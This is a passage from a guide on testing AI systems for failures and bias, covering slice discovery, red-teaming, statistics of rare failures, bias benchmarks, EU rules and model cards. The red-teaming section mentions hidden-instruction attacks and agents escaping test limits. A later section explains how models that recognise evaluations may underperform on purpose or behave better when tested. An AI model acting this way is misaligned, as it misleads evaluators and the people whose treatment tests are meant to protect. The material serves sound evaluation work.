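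The versions tested are long out of date, but the results show how much a benchmark can miss. One research model was 91.5% accurate on benchmark sentences containing a negation but failed 85% of the time on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

The method also helped experienced testers. The Microsoft team already added examples to its benchmarks after fixing bugs, but it still found many previously unknown bugs in a five-hour session. In a separate trial, 18 people spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 significant bugs, those with a list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. With six people in each group, these averages are rough, but the list seems to have helped far more than the templates did.

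The tests cover only behaviours that someone thought to put in the grid. A tool can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer twice. Ribeiro and colleagues caution that a model may be unfair even if it passes their simple fairness tests.

### Automatic search for weak slices

A slice is a set of inputs that share a description, such as scanned CVs from applicants with foreign diplomas. Slice discovery searches for slices with high error rates, so the tester doesn't have to guess where the problem is. It starts from a test set where the correct answers are known and the tool's errors are marked.

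For data in tables, Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, score each slice by its error and its size:

score = α × (slice's error rate/overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (size of test set/size of slice − 1).

The setting α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of error relative to size. SliceLine first scores slices defined by one trait, then combines traits into pairs, triples and so on. It can safely skip most combinations, because adding a trait never makes a slice larger or increases its total number of errors. It returns a short list of the highest-scoring slices. Suppose the CV tool is wrong on 8% of 10,000 CVs, but on 32% of the 500 scanned CVs from people with foreign diplomas. With α at 0.95, that slice scores 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 19 = 1.9.

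With the setting at 0.5, the value in the paper's listing of the algorithm, no slice can score above zero, because a slice would need to contain more errors than the whole test set. SliceLine returns only positive scores, so a tester who kept that value would get an empty list and might wrongly conclude that the model has no weak slices. By default, SliceLine also ignores slices with fewer than 32 rows or 1% of the data, whichever is larger, so in a test set of 10,000 people it would not report a failure confined to a group of 60.

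Because images have no columns to search, *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a model that represents images and text as points in the same space. It groups images that lie close together and have similar errors, then finds the words closest to each group. The method suits problems like one in chest X-rays, where models learned to recognise a collapsed lung from the drain that doctors insert to treat it. These models often miss the condition in patients without a drain, who may need help most urgently.

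In tests on 1,235 settings with a known weak slice, Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the slice's exact name in 35% of settings. Domino missed almost two thirds of the known slices, so if it finds nothing, that is weak evidence that a model has no weak slices.

Later methods try to describe the slices better. *AttributionScanner* (2024) warns that Domino can produce less meaningful slices when the images are unlike those its underlying model was trained on. *HiBug2* (2025) searches combinations of descriptive tags, and *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies SliceLine to traits such as how much of a person is hidden from view. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, which uses a language model to find examples that match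 a tester's description of a suspected slice. It needs no ready-made columns, but the tester again has to suspect a particular slice first.

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) notes that when software searches many slices, some will look bad by chance. The same multiple-testing problem arises with small groups, so testers should check each slice on new data. No slicing method can find failures on inputs that are missing from the test set. For example, if the provider collected only single-column CVs, testers would not find the layout problem.

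### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Testers start with access to the system and a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, called a threat model. They try an input, study the result and use it to choose the next input, so they can follow leads that a fixed test would miss. Someone red-teaming the CV tool might hide instructions in white text, or upload two people's CVs as one file. Red-teaming produces a collection of inputs that caused failures.

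Software can do some of this work. For image models, the fast gradient sign method calculates how the model's error responds to each pixel, then shifts every pixel very slightly in the direction that increases the error:

altered image = original image + ε × sign(gradient of the error).

Mercolli and colleagues tested a model that outlines the liver in CT scans. Adding noise that a person would hardly notice made the outline clearly worse. Such noise is unlikely to arise by accident, so the test shows how bad the worst case can be but doesn't predict everyday errors. For language models, one model can write thousands of prompts and another can grade the answers, but people then need to check a sample of the grades.

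Red-teaming results depend heavily on the testers' skill, time and access. A report of "no failures found" may mean that the system is sound or that the testers were weak, so the record should include who tested the system, for how long and with what access. Red-teaming can also do damage. Pan and his co-authors cite cybersecurity evaluations in which AI agents escaped their intended limits and affected real systems, and therefore recommend isolated test environments and lists of permitted targets.

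### What an exam of easy questions found

*Humanity's First Exam* tested 18 language models on 544 easy questions, which people wrote and selected through a similar search for failures. The writers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. They then wrote close variants, and at least one model had to get each of those wrong too. Four people answered each original question, typically in about a minute, and got 90.8% of those in the final exam right.

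The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right on all four questions in a group. The failures were often confined to one question. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had just one question that the model got wrong, and it answered the other three correctly in all six runs. A tester who tried one question from such a group would miss the problem three times out of four. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one group about spatial reasoning, the 18 models failed one question in 78 of 108 runs and the other three a combined 11 times.

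Giving Gemini 4 Carbon more time to reason raised its floor from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on questions about seeing. A provider should therefore test a model with the settings that deployers will use. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to answer the same questions repeatedly, so the exam does not show that people are more consistent than models.

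### Turning a finding into a recorded failure mode

One bad output could be a fluke or a mistake in the test, so testers should first run the same input several times and check that the expected answer is right. In an audit, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 groups of questions that people found easy, because of problems such as ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers.

Next, testers change one feature at a time until they know what triggers the failure. They estimate how often it will occur in use by multiplying the share of real inputs that contain the trigger by the failure rate when the trigger is present. They can rate severity on a scale like the one in the CheckList study, which runs from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in use). When a new person rated the bugs in that study, the totals were nearly identical to the originals. People can probably agree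 more easily about a failure they can all see than about the imagined ones in an FMEA.

The provider's record for the CV tool might read:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A two-column CV with the work history on the right |
| Effect | The tool reads no work history and rejects a qualified applicant |
| Evidence | Version 2.3 rejected 46 of 50 qualified applicants' CVs in this layout, and 3 of the same 50 in one column |
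| Frequency | 3% of qualified applicants use the layout, so the failure affects about 2.8% of them |
| Severity | 4 of 5: the applicant loses the chance of an interview and is unlikely to learn why |
| Action | Replace the software that extracts the text, and until then send these CVs to a recruiter |
| Standing test | 50 pairs of CVs that differ only in layout, run before every release |

Pan et al. suggest comparing failure modes by multiplying the probability of each failure by its average severity. They warn that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so a record should state the worst plausible effect as well as the average.

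The measured frequency can then replace the guess in the FMEA. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) recommends updating the risk analysis with test results and keeping the evidence in a history file like those kept for medical devices. Without this record, people outside the development team may never learn what the tests found. *Extending AI Failure Modes* counts it as a governance failure when a developer discovers what makes a model fail but does not document it for the people who approve the model's use.

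The standing test set shows whether a repair worked and whether the fault comes back. Old failures can remain useful for years. Humanity's First Exam tested 18 models, and the 16 released after its questions were collected still failed some of them. But a provider can train a model to pass familiar questions without fixing the underlying weakness. For this reason, Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept 432 private.

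### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that n independent tests produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which also gave the limit on false matches in face recognition. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one failure occurs in n tests, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the provider needs about 47,000 tests in total, with no further failures, to support the same claim.

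Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 30,000, three times better than the claim requires, has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. Checking time depends on who judges the answers. Software can check 30,000 outputs quickly, but two recruiters who each spent five minutes on every one of 30,000 CVs would need 5,000 hours between them.

The tests must also be independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand sentences built from 100 templates provide much less evidence than 30,000 sentences from different customers, because a template tends to succeed or fail as a whole. Failures in real use also cluster. Pan and colleagues analysed how often test drivers or the software switched self-driving cars out of autonomous mode in California. After allowing for mileage and trend, Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and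 Pony AI's about three times as much. Ignoring this clustering would make the estimated rates look more certain than they were.

### Why chosen edge cases give no frequency

A set of difficult inputs shows where a system fails, but the failure rate on that set mostly reflects how the testers chose the inputs. To estimate the failure rate in real use, testers need to weight the failure rate for each condition by how often that condition occurs in real inputs, as they would for oversampled groups.

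Suppose the tool fails on 92% of two-column CVs and 6% of ordinary ones. A test set split evenly between the two gives a failure rate of 49%. If only 3% of real applicants use two columns, the failure rate in use is 8.6%. At a design agency where 40% of applicants use them, the failure rate is also about 40%. A provider should publish the rate for each type of CV so that deployers can weight the rates by their own mix of applicants.

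Weighting works only if the testers drew the inputs within each condition at random. It cannot correct a set that they filtered for failures, as Kelly and colleagues did, because nobody knows how many easy questions the models would have answered correctly. Incident reports have a similar gap because they record failures but not total uses. In the California data, the four companies rank differently by total events than by events per mile.

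Targeted tests are the most efficient way to study a rare condition. If a condition occurs in 0.1% of inputs, 30,000 random tests will include only about 30 examples of it. If 300 randomly chosen examples of the condition produce no failures, the failure rate within the condition is probably no more than about 1%, so the condition adds at most about 1 in 100,000 to the overall failure rate.

### When to stop, and what nobody imagined

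Searching can't prove that a system has no failures left, so the test plan should set a stopping rule in advance. A budget alone is a poor rule because a provider can set it low. Two rough statistical estimates can help testers decide when to stop.

Testers can roughly estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen only once by the total number of failures. If a red team has logged 200 failures and ten kinds appear only once, the chance is about 5%. This estimate holds only while the team keeps searching in the same way, since testers with other skills may quickly find something new.

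The other estimate compares the findings of two teams that work separately. If one team finds 20 failure modes, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are found by both, the estimated total is 20 × 15/10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious failures.

The severity of a missed failure also matters. MITRE's *We're Not Done Yet* describes a British case in which voice recognition software checked for fraud in English tests that some foreigners had to pass. The government did not understand how high the error rate was, and undertrained staff reviewed the results. The government cancelled thousands of visas and deported people in error. For a tool with such consequences, a 5% chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is a reason to keep testing.

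Tests can miss failures that the testers don't imagine. For example, two teams of hospital staff failed to list missed antibiotic doses, the most commonly reported problem. This is less of a problem when testing a random sample of real cases, because the rule of three covers failures of every kind, including those nobody thought of. But the testers still have to recognise a failure when they see one, and anyone who judged the health tool only by its cost predictions would have missed its failure.

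Random sampling cannot rule out a disaster that happens once in ten million uses. A provider has to limit the damage from such disasters without knowing their cause, for example by requiring a person's approval before an irreversible step. It also has to make it easy for deployers and the people affected to report what went wrong.

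## Testing general-purpose language models

The provider of a general-purpose language model cannot test it on a random sample of real cases, as the provider of the CV tool can, because it does not know everything the model will be used for. A recruiter may use the model to rank applicants, a clinic may use it to summarise patients' notes, and other customers will use it in ways the provider never considered. The EU has written separate rules for these models, and researchers have built other tests for bias in them. The tests can expose unequal treatment, but a good score is weak evidence that a model will treat people equally in a particular use.

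### What changes when a model has no single purpose

Most measures of group bias compare a tool's output with a label, such as whether an applicant was qualified. If someone asks a language model to improve a cover letter, many different answers can be good, so an error rate has no obvious meaning. The population also varies with the task. People who use a model for homework differ in traits and base rates from people whose CVs it ranks, so one figure cannot describe both groups. A provider can measure bias separately for each task and let deployers weight the results by their own use, but it still has to choose which tasks to test.

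Free text is also hard to score. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) uses several benchmarks to check language models against the EU AI Act. In one of them, BOLD, the model continues sentence openings from Wikipedia, and software rates the result for toxicity, sentiment and gendered language. The rating software can be biased too. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts about one group and 2% of those about another, a model that writes only harmless texts about both groups will show a gap of 3 percentage points. People should therefore check a sample of the ratings for each group.

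Small changes in a prompt can also change the result substantially. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) illustrates this with published privacy results for an early version of GPT-4. Testers put email addresses into the model's input and tried to get the model to reveal them. It did so in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of a disclosure, in 51% after one example and in 84% after three. The average, 45%, does not show this variation. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore grade a model by its worst result and record whether the failure is isolated or widespread. As with red-teaming, a reader also needs to know the test conditions. To test for bias, a provider could run every question in several wordings and publish the range of results.

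### Ambiguous questions and the BBQ score

BBQ is a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine protected characteristics, such as age and disability. In half of them, the text doesn't contain the answer, so a model that names a person is guessing, and its guesses may follow a stereotype. An item in the style of BBQ might read as follows.

| Version | Text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | A 24-year-old and a 71-year-old were trying out a booking app. Who found it confusing? | Cannot tell |
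| Clear, against the stereotype | The same, but the 71-year-old finished in a minute and the 24-year-old kept asking for help | The 24-year-old |
| Clear, in line with the stereotype | The same, with the two people swapped | The 71-year-old |

Testers also ask the opposite question, "Who found it easy?", so that a habit of always naming the older person does not count as a stereotype. For the clear questions, the bias score is

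2 × (answers that match the stereotype ÷ answers that name a person) − 1.

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the answers show no overall bias in either direction. For ambiguous questions, testers multiply the score by the error rate, because a model that usually answers "cannot tell" has fewer chances to do harm.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 ambiguous questions. It correctly replies "cannot tell" 900 times, names the stereotyped person 80 times and names the other person 20 times. Its bias score is (2 × 80/100 − 1) × 0.1 = 0.06. A second model replies "cannot tell" only 500 times, names the stereotyped person 265 times and names the other person 235 times. Its bias score is (2 × 265/500 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.03. The second model looks half as biased, although it gave more than three times as many stereotyped answers. A provider should therefore publish accuracy next to the bias score.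 It should also publish results for both the ambiguous and the clear questions, since a model that always replied "cannot tell" would get a perfect result on the ambiguous questions even though it answered every clear question wrongly.

BBQ differs from a real decision in that it lets a model answer "cannot tell". An employer who asks for the best five of 200 applicants does not offer that option. The questions have also been public since 2022, so a model may have learned them in training. They draw mainly on stereotypes common in the United States, so a good score is weaker evidence about prejudice elsewhere, such as against Roma applicants in Slovakia.

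### Changing only a name or a trait

A paired-prompt test is closer to a real decision. Testers change only a name or a stated trait in a request and compare the answers, which applies CheckList's invariance test to people.

Anthropic's 2023 discrimination evaluation covered 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan. Testers made 135 versions of each decision by varying the age, gender and race of the person it concerned, and recorded the probability the model assigned to answering "yes". Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour people over 60. Stating in the prompt that discrimination was illegal greatly reduced these differences. The results are too old to describe current models, but the test design is still useful.

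The evaluation measured gaps in log-odds:

gap = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities of a "yes". On this scale, the difference between 98% and 97% is 0.42, while the difference between 55% and 50% is only 0.20. This makes sense if refusals matter most, because refusals rise by half in the first case, from 2% to 3%. A reader who sees only the log-odds cannot tell how many people a gap affects, so testers should report the probabilities as well.

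Pairing makes a test much more sensitive. Suppose a model reads 1,000 CVs, each under two names, and recommends or rejects them.

| | Recommended under name B | Rejected under name B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended under name A | 560 | 35 |
| Rejected under name A | 15 | 390 |

The model recommends 59.5% of CVs with name A and 57.5% with name B, a gap of 2 points. Because each CV is tested with both names, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so the gap is clearly larger than chance would explain. With two separate groups of 1,000 applicants, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and the same gap could not be distinguished from chance. The groups would have to be about ten times as large to match the precision of the paired test.

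The table also shows that 50 decisions (5%) changed with the name. A language model can give different answers to an identical prompt, so testers should first send each CV twice under the *same* name. If 4% of decisions change in that test, most of the 50 changes were not caused by the name, though the imbalance between 35 and 15 would still need an explanation.

Ranking studies tend to report larger effects. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) had three language models match more than 500 CVs to job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests and names associated with women in 11%. These percentages measure how often a preference appeared, not how large it was. When two CVs are nearly equal, a tiny preference can decide their order every time, but it would rarely put a weak applicant above a strong one. Such preferences therefore matter more when an employer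 interviews only the top five applicants than when it interviews everyone above a low cut-off.

A changed name is also an imperfect stand-in for a group. It may suggest class, age or religion as well as ethnicity, and a gap between two names may not hold for other names from the same groups. Testers can use a long list of names for each group, but they still won't detect bias related to other differences between real applicants, such as foreign diplomas or career breaks, unless they vary those too.

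### Differences between languages and dialects

People who write in a less common language or dialect may get worse answers. A drop from 90% accuracy in English to 81% in another language nearly doubles the error rate. Testers usually translate one set of questions into many languages. Poor translations can make questions harder, so native speakers need to check them. Questions written by speakers of the language can also cover local laws and customs that a translated set omits.

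In one robustness test, Guldimann and colleagues reword questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, using other dialects, spelling mistakes or paraphrases, and measure how much the model's performance changes. Averaging these changes can hide a large loss in one dialect, so a provider should report each dialect separately and treat the results as evidence about bias as well as robustness.

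A model may also show bias based on how people write. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models similar statements in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. The models assigned the speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. When the researchers asked about Black people directly, the models' answers were much more favourable. Training on human feedback had improved the answers to direct questions but not the judgements based on dialect. A test that names the group can therefore miss prejudice that affects applicants who never state their ethnicity.

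### What the EU requires of model providers

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider of a hiring tool, even when it builds that tool on someone else's language model. The provider of the underlying model has separate, lighter duties. It must draw up technical documentation that includes the results of its evaluations, and give companies that build on the model "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations". The documentation must also describe "methods to detect identifiable biases, where applicable" in the training data. Guldimann and colleagues think that this duty and the Act's recitals together imply that providers should at least monitor bias during development. That is a generous reading, because the clause is about data and applies only "where applicable". The documentation duties do not apply to models with freely available weights unless those models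 pose systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, a form of red-teaming. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and the Commission was to start enforcing them a year later.

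Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. In its transparency chapter, included in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), they commit to keeping documentation up to date and informing companies that build on their models. The chapter on systemic risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also requires providers to identify and analyse systemic risks, decide whether they are acceptable and reduce those that are not. As with high-risk systems, providers set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk.

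The chapter's standards for evaluations would improve any bias test. They include using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, varying the prompts, and showing how the test differs from real use. But a provider has to apply them to discrimination only if it identifies discrimination as a systemic risk.

### Where discrimination stands among the Code's risks

The drafters never gave discrimination a prominent place in the GPAI Code of Practice. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) objected that the first draft listed bias last among the risks and treated it narrowly. By the third draft, it was on a list of optional risks, according to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

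The final Code names four risks that every signatory must consider:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs.

Discrimination is not listed as a separate risk, although the entry on manipulation mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics. "Non-discrimination" appears among the examples that providers draw on when they list further risks, and "discriminatory bias" appears among the model tendencies that could cause a systemic risk. A provider must therefore consider discrimination but may conclude that it needs no full assessment.

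The dispute is over what makes a risk systemic. Under the Code, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Ordinary bias fits this definition poorly because small and old models show it too. The experts who led the drafting expected only 5 to 15 providers to have these duties, so the rules would miss most biased models anyway. CDT replies that the definition is too narrow and that the Act's recital on systemic risk mentions harmful bias and discrimination.

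CDT's position is stronger if scale counts as well as capability. If five employers use different tools, and each tool independently rejects a qualified applicant 20% of the time, the chance that all five reject her is about 1 in 3,000. If all five tools rely on one model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 1 in 5. The Code recognises that a risk may grow with a model's reach, but treats reach only as a contributing factor. Testing for this kind of harm mostly falls to companies that build hiring tools, which can't see how many others use the same model.

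### COMPL-AI's scores and their limits

Guldimann and colleagues tried to turn the whole Act into a set of tests. They started from six ethical principles in the Act's recitals, derived technical requirements from them, and matched the requirements to existing benchmarks. One principle, human oversight, yielded no requirement for the model itself, which left five. They then tested 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on up to 23 benchmarks. They scored each benchmark from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and combined the scores with a simple average.

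The suite separates bias into stereotyped or prejudiced output and unequal treatment in decisions. It tests for the first with the benchmarks BBQ, BOLD and RedditBias. For the second, it checks whether a model's guesses about people's income depend on their sex, and whether it recommends the same things to people with different protected traits. Results for five of the 12 models show that the two kinds of score have little in common.

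| Model | Overall | Capabilities | Absence of stereotypes | Equal treatment in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Yi-34B Chat | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2-70B Chat | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Qwen1.5-72B Chat | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.37 |

Across all 12 models, the correlation between the last two columns is about −0.54, so models with fewer stereotypes tended to do slightly worse on equal treatment. This could be chance, since there are so few models and several are from the same family. Some stereotype tests also could not run on the closed models. Still, these results give a buyer no reason to expect fairer decisions from a model with a good stereotype score.

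The low scores for equal treatment also need careful interpretation. If men in the test data really earn more on average, the conflict between equal selection rates and accuracy could explain part of them.

The overall score is even harder to interpret. Equal treatment makes up only a tenth of it, so if GPT-4 Turbo's score for equal treatment fell from 0.50 to zero, its overall score would drop only from 0.84 to 0.79, still level with the third-best model. The privacy and data governance benchmarks were ineffective because they checked only for particular books and personal details and almost never detected them. Every model therefore scored 0.99 or 1.00 on this principle. Excluding it lowers GPT-4 Turbo's overall score to 0.80 and reduces the score of the weakest model, Llama 2-7B, from 0.72 to 0.65, the largest drop of any model.

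Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge such gaps. They found no adequate tool for testing whether a model can explain its output, and they could not examine the training data. They also could not determine legal compliance from the scores, because no standard sets a pass mark. They still concluded that none of the models complied with the Act, but they based this on missing information about training rather than on test results. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, add that a single compliance score cannot guide repairs, because an engineer needs to know which provision the model violates and which dataset or component is responsible.

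IT Brief UK describes a more recent test of whether newer models act lawfully when a task invites them to break the law. The test platform, LARA, puts models into ten scenarios based on EU data protection law and the AI Act. Claude Opus 4.7 acted lawfully in about 54% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 10%. These results are poor for models that can presumably state the rules correctly when asked, but the percentages are rough because there were only ten scenarios. The topics included manipulation, psychological profiling and misuse of personal data, but IT Brief UK does not list discrimination among them.

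### How much of the Code the usual benchmarks cover

In 2025, researchers checked six benchmarks that developers often cite to see which of the capabilities and tendencies in the Code each question tests. They used a language model to classify all 194,955 questions, after it had agreed well with human experts on a sample of about 600.

Bias appears to be one of the best-covered subjects, with 56,249 questions, but 96% of these come from BBQ. Any weakness in BBQ therefore affects almost all of the public evidence on bias in these six sets. The sets have few or no questions on several dangerous capabilities: 31 on offensive cyber skills, 5 on autonomous operation, and none on evading human oversight or self-replication.

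The study's headline percentages depend on how the researchers weighted the benchmarks, and they changed the weighting when they revised the paper.

| Tendency | Share of all questions | Average share across the six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Making things up | 53.7% | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 28.9% | 17.2% |
| Unreliable performance | 18.6% | 31.2% |

An early version led with the shares in the middle column, which large benchmarks dominate. The revised version leads with the averages, which give a benchmark of 790 questions the same weight as one of 115,700. As a result, bias drops from second place to third. One question can count towards several tendencies, so neither column has to add up to 100%. The revised version's totals differ slightly between tables, for example 56,249 and 55,831 questions on bias.

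Some of the classifications look wrong. The sorting model labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic problems, as tests of whether a model uses its abilities harmfully. It also labeled 9,502 questions as tests of handling images or sound, though most of them come from MMLU, which is text-only. The study reports 88% coverage for harmful manipulation, but most of the questions it counts are about made-up facts and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test persuasion or deception directly.

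The researchers also used a list of 13 capabilities and nine tendencies, while the final Code has 14 and ten. The missing capability, one that "could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", is closely related to discrimination. The main finding still holds, since no plausible rate of sorting errors would turn 31 questions on cyberattacks into thorough coverage. However, it applies only to these six benchmarks. Developers also commission specialised tests, and some keep the results confidential.

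### Models that suspect a test

Current models often identify a prompt as a possible test, and some write this in their reasoning before they answer. The Code lists the ability to recognise an evaluation among the capabilities that may create systemic risk, and its definition of deception includes recognising an evaluation and deliberately underperforming. In bias tests, the more likely problem is that a model behaves better than usual.

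The effect on a result is easy to calculate. If a model suspects a test in a share *a* of the prompts, then

measured gap = a × gap when it suspects a test + (1 − a) × gap when it does not.

Suppose the model treats two groups equally when it classifies a question as a test, but otherwise recommends 10 percentage points fewer people from one of them. If it classifies 90% of the test questions as tests, testers will measure a gap of 1 point, well within the 5-point tolerance in the CV tool's bias profile. Real applicants would face a gap of up to 10 points. Adding more questions of the same kind would make the testers' estimate more precise, but no closer to the gap that applicants face.

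Testers could analyse only the prompts where the model's reasoning contains no sign of suspicion. That would leave 100 of every 1,000 pairs and make the standard error about three times as large. The remaining prompts may also be unusual, and a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Training a model not to mention its suspicions would make them harder to detect and might not change its behaviour.

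Whether a model can recognise that it is being tested matters more for some tests than for others. A BBQ question, which describes two people and offers three answers, is plainly a test question. A high score shows that a model *can* avoid a stereotype when the situation calls for it, so BBQ is closer to a capability test than to a limitation evaluation. Testers can make a paired-prompt test look much more like ordinary work by using real job adverts and anonymised CVs, sending each version in a separate session so that the model never receives both together, and copying the instructions that the employer will use.

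A deployer can also compare the groups' results in real decisions. If the gap is 1 point in the test and 6 points among real applicants, the test may have missed something, although the applicants may also differ in their qualifications. This check requires data on each person's group, and it needs far more people than the test did because real applicants do not come in matched pairs.

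## Writing limitations into the documentation

A deployer can compare its own results with the provider's only if it knows what the provider measured, on whom and under what conditions. Under Annex IV of the EU AI Act, much of this goes into a file for the authorities. Customers usually get a shorter document, and the best-known format for it is the model card.

### The model card, field by field

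Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. It has nine sections, which the provider of the CV tool might fill in like this:

| Section | What the provider records | Possible entry for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact address | Version 2.4, September 2026 |
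| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses that are out of scope | Recommending applicants for customer-service interviews; not for engineers or nurses |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that could affect performance, and which of them the results cover | Results cover age and first language; disability is relevant but untested |
| Metrics | The measures, the cut-off and the reasons for choosing them | Share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected at a cut-off of 60 |
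| Evaluation data | The test data, why the provider chose it and how it prepared it | 1,200 qualified applicants from five employers |
| Training data | The same details if possible, or at least the mix of groups | Past hiring records, 4% of them from people writing in a second language |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations, with confidence intervals | Error rates by age, by first language and by both together |
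| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and what the provider did about them | A wrongly rejected applicant may never learn why |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps and advice | No results for scanned CVs |

The "factors" section is the most useful for exposing gaps, because the provider lists what could affect performance separately from what it tested and has to explain any difference. Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving several error rates under "metrics", because missed cases and false alarms matter to different readers.

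"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two completed example cards. One describes a model that detects smiles and gives its error rates by age and gender, with 95% confidence intervals. When the model labelled older men as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. According to the card, the data did not record skin type. The training and test pictures both came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, so the results are weak evidence of how the model performs on photographs of other people.

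The other card covers two versions of Perspective, a service that scores how toxic an online comment is. The first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later version did better, which is a good reason to update a card with every release. However, the card's only metric is "pinned AUC", which measures how well the scores separate toxic from harmless comments across all cut-offs. A newspaper's moderator could not use it to work out how many harmless comments about gay people Perspective would flag.

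Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to serve engineers, buyers, policymakers and the people a model affects. Two pages can hardly serve all these readers, because an engineer needs the test data, while a rejected applicant needs to know how to challenge the decision. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledged that a card's reliability depends on its writer, and doubted that anyone could soon standardise the format enough to prevent misleading results.

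### Datasheets and system cards

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first released in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a datasheet to accompany each dataset. It covers why the dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the intended readers as the dataset's creators and users. A datasheet can reveal sampling bias or a doubtful label before anyone trains a model. It does not cover the trained model's errors, which can differ between two models trained on the same data.

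AI laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards with their major models. These often run to more than a hundred pages and describe tests of dangerous capabilities, harmful requests, safeguards and behaviour such as deception. The model card template is poorly suited to reporting such tests. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the template predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments.

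Most readers of system cards are probably researchers, regulators, journalists and large customers. The cards are less useful to an employer. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, includes results on the BBQ questions, but nobody can convert those into an error rate for ranking CVs. A company that builds a hiring tool on such a model therefore has to test the finished tool and write its own card.

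### Rewriting a vague limitation

"May perform less well for some groups" is true whether the gap is one percentage point or forty. It warns the deployer without helping it decide anything. The CV provider could replace the sentence with this entry:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Group | Applicants who write their CV in a second language, compared with native speakers |
| Metric | Share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected: 108 of 600 second-language applicants (18%) and 60 of 600 native speakers (10%) |
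| Interval | The gap is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 12 |
| Test conditions | Version 2.4, cut-off of 60 out of 100, typed CVs for customer-service jobs at five employers; two recruiters judged who was qualified without seeing the scores |
| Consequence | Of every 100 qualified second-language applicants, about 18 lose the chance of an interview, 8 more than among native speakers |
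| Instruction | A recruiter must read every CV that scores 40 to 59 before the employer rejects it. This is about 15% of CVs. Without this step, the tool does not meet its acceptance criterion |

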